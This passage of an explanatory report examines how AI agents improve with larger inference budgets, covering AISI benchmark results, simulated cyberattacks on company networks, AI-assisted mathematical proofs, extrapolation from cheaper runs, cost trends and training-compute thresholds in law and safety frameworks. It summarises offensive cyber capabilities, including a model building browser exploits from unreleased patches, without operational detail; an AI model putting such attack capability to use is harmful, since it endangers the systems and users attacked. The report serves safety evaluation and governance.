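Eventually the record gets too long for the model to read at once. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier steps with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues do this whenever the record exceeds 130,000 tokens. A summary can leave out something that matters later, but an agent with a computer can also keep notes and code in files.

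Budgets for agents usually count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and the model rereads the record of the run so far at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record reaches 130,000 tokens after 65 steps, and the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 65), or about 4.3 million. At that average of about 66,000 tokens per step, a budget of ten million lasts for roughly 150 steps and yields only about 300,000 tokens of new text. Actual runs look similar. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 steps on one software benchmark take about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step.

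### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The companies released them between May 2025 and March 2026, so all six are now well behind the best available. The tests were:

- TerminalBench, with 86 jobs to do by typing commands into a computer
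- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 problems from real software projects
- FrontierMath, with 12 very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 questions that require expert knowledge
- HealthBench, with 100 medical conversations, graded against criteria that doctors wrote

Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. In the feedback condition, the model received a result after every submission, either right or wrong or, on HealthBench, a partial score, and the run ended with the first fully correct answer. In the other condition, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In both, it could revise the answer or try a quite different approach.

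The paper also includes earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. The first tested ten models on 71 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The second, The Last Ones, tested five models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

For the five main tests, the table compares the usual published budget, or the top of its range, with the largest budget in the study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

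| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

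TerminalBench and HealthBench have similar values in the fourth column, but the budget rose 625-fold on HealthBench and only 1.4-fold on TerminalBench, so the TerminalBench rate is a rough guess. Even so, all six models were improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, whereas all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Performance on SWE-Bench Pro levelled off, but at a high budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

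The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. It comes from only 12 problems worth 8.3 points each, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems per run. The gain also varied between models by about as much as the average gain itself, and the newer models may have seen some of these problems in training.

Flat curves partly reflect when runs stopped. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run once a model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended this way, with most of the extra budget unspent, and only 8% used up their tokens. A system that pushed the models towards different approaches might have benefited more from the extra budget.

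### What newer models do with the tokens

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues could analyse task by task, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity exercises, both reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved less consistently, as newer models needed fewer tokens per solved task on four benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

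On FrontierMath, the older models Opus 4 and GPT-5 also levelled off at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving. Training had therefore changed how much a model gains from inference compute, as well as how well it does at any given budget. Although newer models do better on average, AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

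An agent can spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts solved 61% of questions and the single attempt solved 42%. On FrontierMath, the short attempts solved 65% and the single attempt 63%, and the short attempts did better only when the total budget was at least nine million tokens. For three of the newest models tested on FrontierMath (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), one long attempt was better even at ten million tokens.

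This fits the theory of serial and parallel compute described earlier. Separate attempts work well on an exam question because it needs one good idea, and each attempt may produce a different one. A long computer task needs many steps that build on each other, so an agent that stops a tenth of the way through has usually achieved nothing.

### Cybersecurity exercises

Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cybersecurity tests, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. But in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular found that models from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50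 million tokens.

Those late successes nearly meet the working definition of qualitatively new behaviour, since the tasks and the test of success stayed the same and only the budget grew. But they involve few tasks, about six (8%) if the set resembled the 71 exercises in the later paper. AISI also says it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the agents might occasionally solve some of these tasks with a smaller budget.

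Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular suggests judging budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Past that point, starting again is a better use of the compute than continuing.

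Longer exercises leave more room for improvement. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, from August 2024 to February 2026, on the 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. Better models made a much larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8.

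In the best of those runs, an agent completed 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both exercises. According to AISI, no model finished the company network exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI has also compared the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 capture-the-flag exercises and 211 software tasks collected by METR, the smallest number of tokens with which any agent succeeded rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

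This relationship helps explain the steady curves. If a test mixes tasks of many lengths, each increase in the budget lets agents complete another group of tasks, much as searching deeper let chess programs solve positions with longer combinations.

AISI illustrates the trend with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions and a week-long task that takes billions. These figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than AISI's own fit. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task should take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which would be hundreds of thousands rather than millions.

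The plot also includes only tasks that some agent has solved, so it shows how many tokens success takes but not whether an agent will succeed. A model that lacks an essential skill can use a billion tokens on a week-long task and still fail. AISI adds that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and that the trend may not hold outside software and cybersecurity.

### Rebuilding whole programs

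MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, probably has the largest budgets of any regular benchmark. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original any number of times, read its documentation and test its own version against a set of examples. A solution must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it can't just store the right answers in a table.

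In one run described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed an unusual case involving dates, so the result did not meet the benchmark's standard.

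Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The public leaderboard now allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while most tasks in the original study allowed one billion tokens and had no time limit. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not.

These programs are public, so the models have probably seen many of them during training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

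On some other software tasks, agents stop improving at much smaller budgets. According to AISI, results from METR suggest that the continued gains at high budgets may not extend to all software engineering, and results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest the same. One likely reason is that the MirrorCode agent can always find out what its program should do by running the original. An agent fixing a bug in a real project often has to guess what the maintainers wanted, and it can't find that out by using more tokens.

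### Open problems in mathematics

The most striking new reach of 2026 is in mathematics. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them, and Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. For four of the AI results, including the two most famous, the companies or mathematicians have described how the work went:

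| Result (2026) | Output tokens | Agents | Time | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better bound on zeros of the zeta function, August | 31 million | about 60 | a day and a half for the second attempt | mostly encouragement |
| Singularity in the Euler equations, September | not given | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | choosing the problem |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, September | 130 billion | about 10,000 | 88 hours | choosing problems, moving agents, passing on ideas |
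| Riemann hypothesis, November | not disclosed | not disclosed | months | expert guidance |

The first began as an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic reports that an employee who is not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When told to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. It raised the bound to 67.2% but did not prove the hypothesis.

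The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that it can. Staff had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each, and set agents to work on all those still open. After about a hundred agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also shared each group's best ideas with the other groups and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

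If most of the 130 billion tokens came from the group of 10,000 agents, each agent wrote about 13 million, or roughly 40 tokens a second for 88 hours. The total was therefore large because many agents worked in parallel, although they were far from independent and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

Estimates of the cost agree fairly well. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, with Navier–Stokes accounting for $6.5 million of that (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Binder estimates a cost of $2.7 million and 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

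Such spending is unusual. For nine other problems with usable data, Binder's estimate averages 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations and $110 per solution, about 24,000 times less compute than Navier–Stokes. Translating a solution into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took more compute than finding it and cost $940 on average. The estimates leave out failed attempts, and Binder warns that they are very uncertain because the companies disclose so little. Even so, if a typical open problem takes around a hundred dollars of inference compute, large budgets explain little of the recent progress, because people could have spent that much on earlier models. In that case, most of the progress must have come from training.

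Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis…*, points out that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, has not said how much of the company's computing power it took. The proof's length, 17 million lines of Lean, does not show how much compute was used. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as expecting most of those lines to be unnecessary. A version with 76,000 lines followed within five days.

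Human guidance mattered more here than in the other cases. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude went far ahead. The timeline in that article runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Counts of those results range from 377 to 706.

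Earlier human mathematics was essential too. According to Quanta Magazine, the Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. The bound on the zeta function combined several published results.

These proofs show that systems made of models, agents and people can now solve problems that no such system solved before, but they are poor evidence about whether more compute is the cause. None of these accounts compares one model at several budgets. Between the failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August and the proof in November, the human guidance and the available mathematics changed, and perhaps the model did too. The Navier–Stokes effort changed models while it was running.

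A single proof also isn't enough to tell how often the same effort would succeed. This hardly matters for most purposes in mathematics, because a theorem only needs to be proved once.

Few people expected the Riemann proof when it came. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035 until just before the announcement. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Forecasters evidently could not predict from smooth benchmark curves which famous problem would be solved next.

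### Where an agent can check its work

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. Proofs written in Lean are the extreme case of checkable work. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities report that several independently written checkers accepted the whole proof within a day of its release. No person could have read its 17 million lines in that time, and a single wrong step could have invalidated the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran further checks of all 175,187 files and found no errors.

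The same kind of check works while an agent is still writing. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude spent about eleven days translating the known proof into Lean. With Lean, the agent finds out at once when a step has failed and can repair it before building on it. A small error rate therefore does not ruin a long proof the way it ruins a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves.

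The two feedback conditions in McFadyen and colleagues' study roughly test AISI's suggestion. If an agent can already check its own work, telling it whether an answer is right should add little. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, submitting further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where they could run code, feedback made no statistically clear difference. SWE-Bench Pro was in between. Further answers there added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, as one would expect if an agent's own tests miss some of what the official tests cover.

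On HealthBench, the models also had no tools, but feedback made no clear difference, perhaps because they saw only a score and not which of the doctors' criteria they had missed. If any answer scoring above the median counts as a success, one long attempt succeeded 50% of the time and the best of ten shorter attempts succeeded 78% of the time. Without feedback, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. So even when a single agent barely improves with more compute, generating several answers can help a lot if someone can pick out the best one.

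Besides being able to check its work, an agent needs something different to try after a failure and an environment that supplies new information. An agent exploring a network gets information about a new machine with each successful step, and a MirrorCode agent gets information whenever it runs the original program. A model gets no new information by rereading the same medical question.

Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, because their ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Such tasks have no exact test, and feedback often comes too late to help. Another model may be able to provide some of the missing judgement. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the submitted answers. On some benchmarks, this closed much of the gap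 between the answer a model would have settled on and the best one it had produced.

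## From growing compute to dangerous capabilities

A developer that wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks gives it practice attacks and counts the successes. The count depends on how many tokens each attempt may use, and other users may later allow far more. The argument that this matters for safety has four premises:

1. Reasoning models and agents belong to the kinds of algorithm that do better with more inference compute.
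2. Part of what they gain is reach, so a larger budget lets them complete tasks that they fail on a smaller one.
3. Some dangerous tasks give an agent frequent and reliable feedback, which is where extra compute helps most.
4. The budgets that people can afford are growing.

If all four hold, a test at one budget gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI calls any score taken while the curve was still rising a lower bound. Longer runs sometimes lower a score, but the bound still holds because a user with a large budget can always use less of it. However, the bound applies only to performance in the test, and a practice network without defenders is easier to attack than a real one.

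### Shrinking returns

The obvious objection to the first two premises is that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured this for four agent systems on four benchmarks, using an Elo rating that compares each system with itself at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept producing better solutions over the whole range, but the gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose to a peak and then declined.

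A natural baseline is an agent that repeatedly starts over. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single fresh attempt 10 times out of 11, which corresponds to 400 Elo on any task. The same arithmetic applies to the random-number game that Jones compared with Hex. An agent that continues one long session gains more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens at some budgets and less at high ones. Once the gain falls below 400 Elo for the last time, new sessions are a better use of tokens, provided someone can tell which solution is best.

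Some tasks stay unsolved at any budget tried. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the usual time limit on Terminal-Bench, and treats a success rate that levels off below 100% as a sign that more time won't solve the remaining tasks. The experiment also supports the argument about lower bounds. Under the usual limit, a model did noticeably better with one harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) than with another, but most of that gap closed when the slower harness got more time.

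At least in cybersecurity, many dangerous tasks seem to require only slightly larger budgets than testers normally allow. Large budgets can therefore matter despite shrinking returns, because someone might pay for enough compute to complete these tasks.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

AISI summarises a model's ability in cybersecurity as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains most of the method:

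1. Estimate how long a human expert would take for each task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run the model on every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.
3. Fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. Read off the time at which the curve passes 80%.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. The fitted curve is logistic, so the log odds of success fall in a straight line, usually when plotted against the logarithm of the time a human takes. The 80% point is where the odds of success are 4 to 1.

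AISI then repeated the fit for different budgets, counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within the budget in question:

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

With twenty times the tokens, the frontier horizon became seven times longer. If the token limit had been the only obstacle, the horizon should have become at least twenty times longer, because the minimum number of tokens used in a successful run grows at most in proportion to the time the task takes a human. Agents must therefore be failing at some long tasks for other reasons, such as a missing skill or an unnoticed mistake.

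The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data. Claude Mythos Preview already solved all six every time with the small budget. AISI says that horizons cannot be calculated without the 2.5-million-token cap, because there are too few failures to locate the point where success drops to 80%. The later estimate at 50 million tokens uses a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from becoming arbitrarily steep when failures are rare. The penalty may therefore account for part of the estimate.

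The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For models released over the past year, AISI finds the trend about 60% steeper when it measures horizons at 50 million tokens. For illustration, if a trend that doubles every 4.7 months became 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months, and the horizon after a year would be 17 times as long instead of 6 times.

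A forecaster who always tests models with the same small token budget will underestimate both how capable they are and how fast they are improving, because newer models make better use of tokens beyond that budget.

### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

Large tests are expensive, so testers would like to predict their results from small ones. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. These figures are realistic enough to work through.

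Going from 2 to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, and the base-10 logarithm of 25 is 1.4. A gain of 25 percentage points over 1.4 tenfold steps is about 18 points per step:

success at budget B = 30% + 18 × log₁₀(B / 50 million)

This line predicts 48% at 500 million tokens. It can't be right everywhere, because it falls to zero at about one million tokens and passes 100% at about 400 billion. Other curves fit the same two points equally well:

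| Budget in tokens | Straight line | S-curve up to 100% | S-curve up to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% | 35% |
| 5 billion | 66% | 90% | 35% |

The line is too low if many of the remaining tasks need only slightly more than 50 million tokens, or if someone improves the harness. It is too high if the model lacks a skill that the remaining tasks require, or if agents spend a growing share of long runs continuing after a fatal mistake. *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that extrapolating a straight line is risky beyond the point where an agent's gains begin to decline.

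Even if the line is the right shape, its slope is uncertain. Suppose each success rate comes from a separate sample of 100 attempts. The prediction for 500 million tokens then has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it ranges from 32% to 64%. For 5 billion tokens, the margin grows to about 23 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same problem for training loss, where uncertainty about the slope widens the range of a forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs. It recommends fitting the curve to some of the pilot runs and checking whether it predicts the rest.

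A tester can get results for every budget below the largest from a single set of runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) considers claims about budgets most credible when they come from replaying completed runs with a lower limit, so that the model, the task and the run all stay the same. Replays can't show results for budgets above the original limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro hardly gained from a higher budget in such a replay, but its runs had stopped at a low limit, which left little to replay.

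AISI lists forecasting high-budget performance from cheaper runs as an open question. For now, extrapolation seems most useful for deciding whether to pay for a larger test. AISI's runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At ten times that cost per run, five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost around $50,000, which is little for a company about to release a frontier model.

### Dangerous tasks with and without feedback

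An agent that tries to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows how much such feedback can change the effect of a budget. It gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard programming tasks and compared several ways of using the same number of tokens:

| Budget in tokens | Reasoning only | Best of several answers | Revising after feedback |
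|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 73% | 78% | 93% |

At 20,000 tokens, the methods that revised after feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks, while the other two had levelled off well below 100%. A tester who stopped at 1,000 tokens would have concluded that revising is the worst method. The size of the final gap is uncertain, because each of the fifteen tasks counts for almost seven percentage points and dividing the budget differently raised the score for reasoning alone to 86.7%. But the reversal between the two rows is too large to depend on one or two tasks.

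Real software offers attackers the same kind of feedback. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download such a model and run it with whatever budget they like, so the developer's own limits don't constrain them.

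Many other dangerous tasks can't be checked by running a program. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon can find out whether the advice works only by doing laboratory work, which takes time, materials and skill. The effects of a campaign to sway voters appear weeks later and are hard to separate from everything else that influenced them. More tokens should help less in such cases, much as scores on medical conversations levelled off early. The model could still be dangerous because of what it learned in training, and a test with a modest token budget would then reveal most of that danger.

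Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Much cybersecurity work is verifiable, so the gap doesn't weaken the argument about cybersecurity itself, but it does limit how far results from cybersecurity can support claims about AI systems that improve themselves.

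Nobody seems to have established whether defence gains as much from compute as attack does. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench, a collection of offensive exercises, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where an agent investigates attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. This compares different models, so it doesn't rule out that a given model would defend better with a larger budget. If defence does gain less, growing budgets would favour attackers.

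### What people can afford

AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026) give a more dramatic example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question. That 750-fold fall is far larger than the roughly 47-fold fall the average trend would have produced.

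The 13-fold fall compares the cheapest model that reached a score at one date with the cheapest that reached it later, so it already includes better models as well as cheaper hardware. It does not mean the same model can use 13 times as many tokens for the same money. On the illustrative line above, 13 times the tokens would add 20 percentage points. A forecaster who added those 20 points and then the improvement expected from next year's model would count that model's efficiency twice.

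One way to avoid this is to estimate the future cost of a fixed ability. If the 13-fold trend applied to browser attacks, which nobody has shown, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Testers who spend $1,000 per run would then see, a little under two years in advance, what someone will be able to do for $10 with whatever model is cheapest by then. This is a good reason to run expensive tests even if few attackers could spend that much today.

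The alternative is to hold the model fixed and count only growth in hardware. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents from chip sales and how well each chip runs them. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the budget for each task grew at the same rate, the model on the illustrative line would gain about 12 points in a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

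But the world's total compute can grow while the compute used per task stays the same, because people may run more tasks instead of longer ones. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Production of that hardware depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

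Demand may also outgrow supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, whereas capacity growing 4.6-fold a year doubles about every five and a half months. A shortage could raise prices and stop costs from falling for a while. It would limit how many people can spend large budgets on compute at once much more than it would limit a single attacker with $1,000.

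### From ability to harm

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. By the same argument, a dangerous new capability would have little effect until people reorganized their work around it.

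That is a good objection to forecasts that predict social effects directly from benchmark scores. It is weaker against forecasts of misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a regulator to give approval or a hospital to reorganize. Slow organizations can even make an attack easier. The Firefox attacks exploited the delay between writing a patch and delivering it to users, which is partly due to human procedure. An AI system that finds the attack faster makes that delay more dangerous.

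Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Faster patching, for example, works regardless of which model an attacker uses or how many tokens the model gets. The argument about budgets supports their advice, because nobody can be sure from one test which attacks will remain out of reach.

There is also a technical gap between showing an ability in a test and causing harm with it. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how the abilities would carry over to defended systems. So there is good evidence for a minimum level of ability, at least in cybersecurity, but how much harm follows depends on defenders as well as on compute.

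### Thresholds for training compute

If inference compute can make up for training compute, laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute may miss dangerous models. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10²⁷, operations. Its training compute would be under both legal thresholds, but it would match models above them. Ord sees plateaus as the main limit, since many techniques stop helping after a few tenfold increases in inference compute, but expects companies to keep finding ways to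 delay these plateaus.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward because current laws apply to a model, which has a fixed amount of training compute, whereas inference compute depends on who uses the model and for what. A regulator could instead lower the threshold to leave a margin. By Ord's rule, to catch every model that could match a 10²⁵ model, the threshold would have to be about 2 × 10²⁴ if users can scale inference tenfold, and 1.6 × 10²² if they can scale it 10,000-fold. The lower threshold would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

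The reply comes from a fellowship run by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The agreement would be less effective if inference compute could replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written independently of MIRI's official views, compares public test results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science exam mentioned above, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300.

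Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires 1.4 tenfold increases in inference compute, or a factor of about 25. The two token counts imply a factor of only 14, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute companies used for training. Since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7, the estimate matches Ord's rule, but the two writers disagree about how far this substitution can continue.

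Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off at high token counts in every release period, and that models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget. On harder tests, extra inference may widen the gap between models with more and less training. On a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from more reasoning as gpt-oss-20b, which had one-ninth of the training compute. On another test, the smaller model gained more. Each of these estimates uses only two effort settings.

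This weakens but doesn't refute Ord's example, which needs the exchange to continue over four tenfold increases. The data come mostly from exams and other verifiable questions in science and mathematics, and exclude methods that select among repeated attempts. AISI's agents kept improving at tens of millions of tokens on tasks with feedback, so plateaus on exams are poor evidence about where an agent attacking a network would stop improving. Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models generally reach their best scores at higher token counts, so the plateau now comes later.

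A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), no longer describes the thresholds as close to breaking and argues that regulators need not abandon them. The most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training, since they can use extra inference too. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar view emerging in the wider literature, that training compute is useful for a first screening but can't be the only test. That seems right, because regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine first, but a model below it may still need testing if it has learned to use a large inference budget.

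Companies can also use inference compute during training, by having a model reason at length and then training its successor on the results, as AlphaGo Zero did with search. Ord notes that this compute does count towards the EU threshold. But the Act's oversight begins only when a company places the model on the European market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally before any regulator saw it. Ruiloba Portilla considers this route harder to dismiss than longer runs of released models, although no one can tell from public data whether companies are using it repeatedly.

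### Safety frameworks and robustness to scale

Early versions of companies' safety rules also focused on training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase. A customer who lets an existing model run twenty times longer does no training, so this would not set off either compute trigger. Both frameworks also had a time-based trigger for progress in fine-tuning, and Anthropic's covered other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic also asked testers to allow for the resources of realistic attackers, which can include a large inference budget. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

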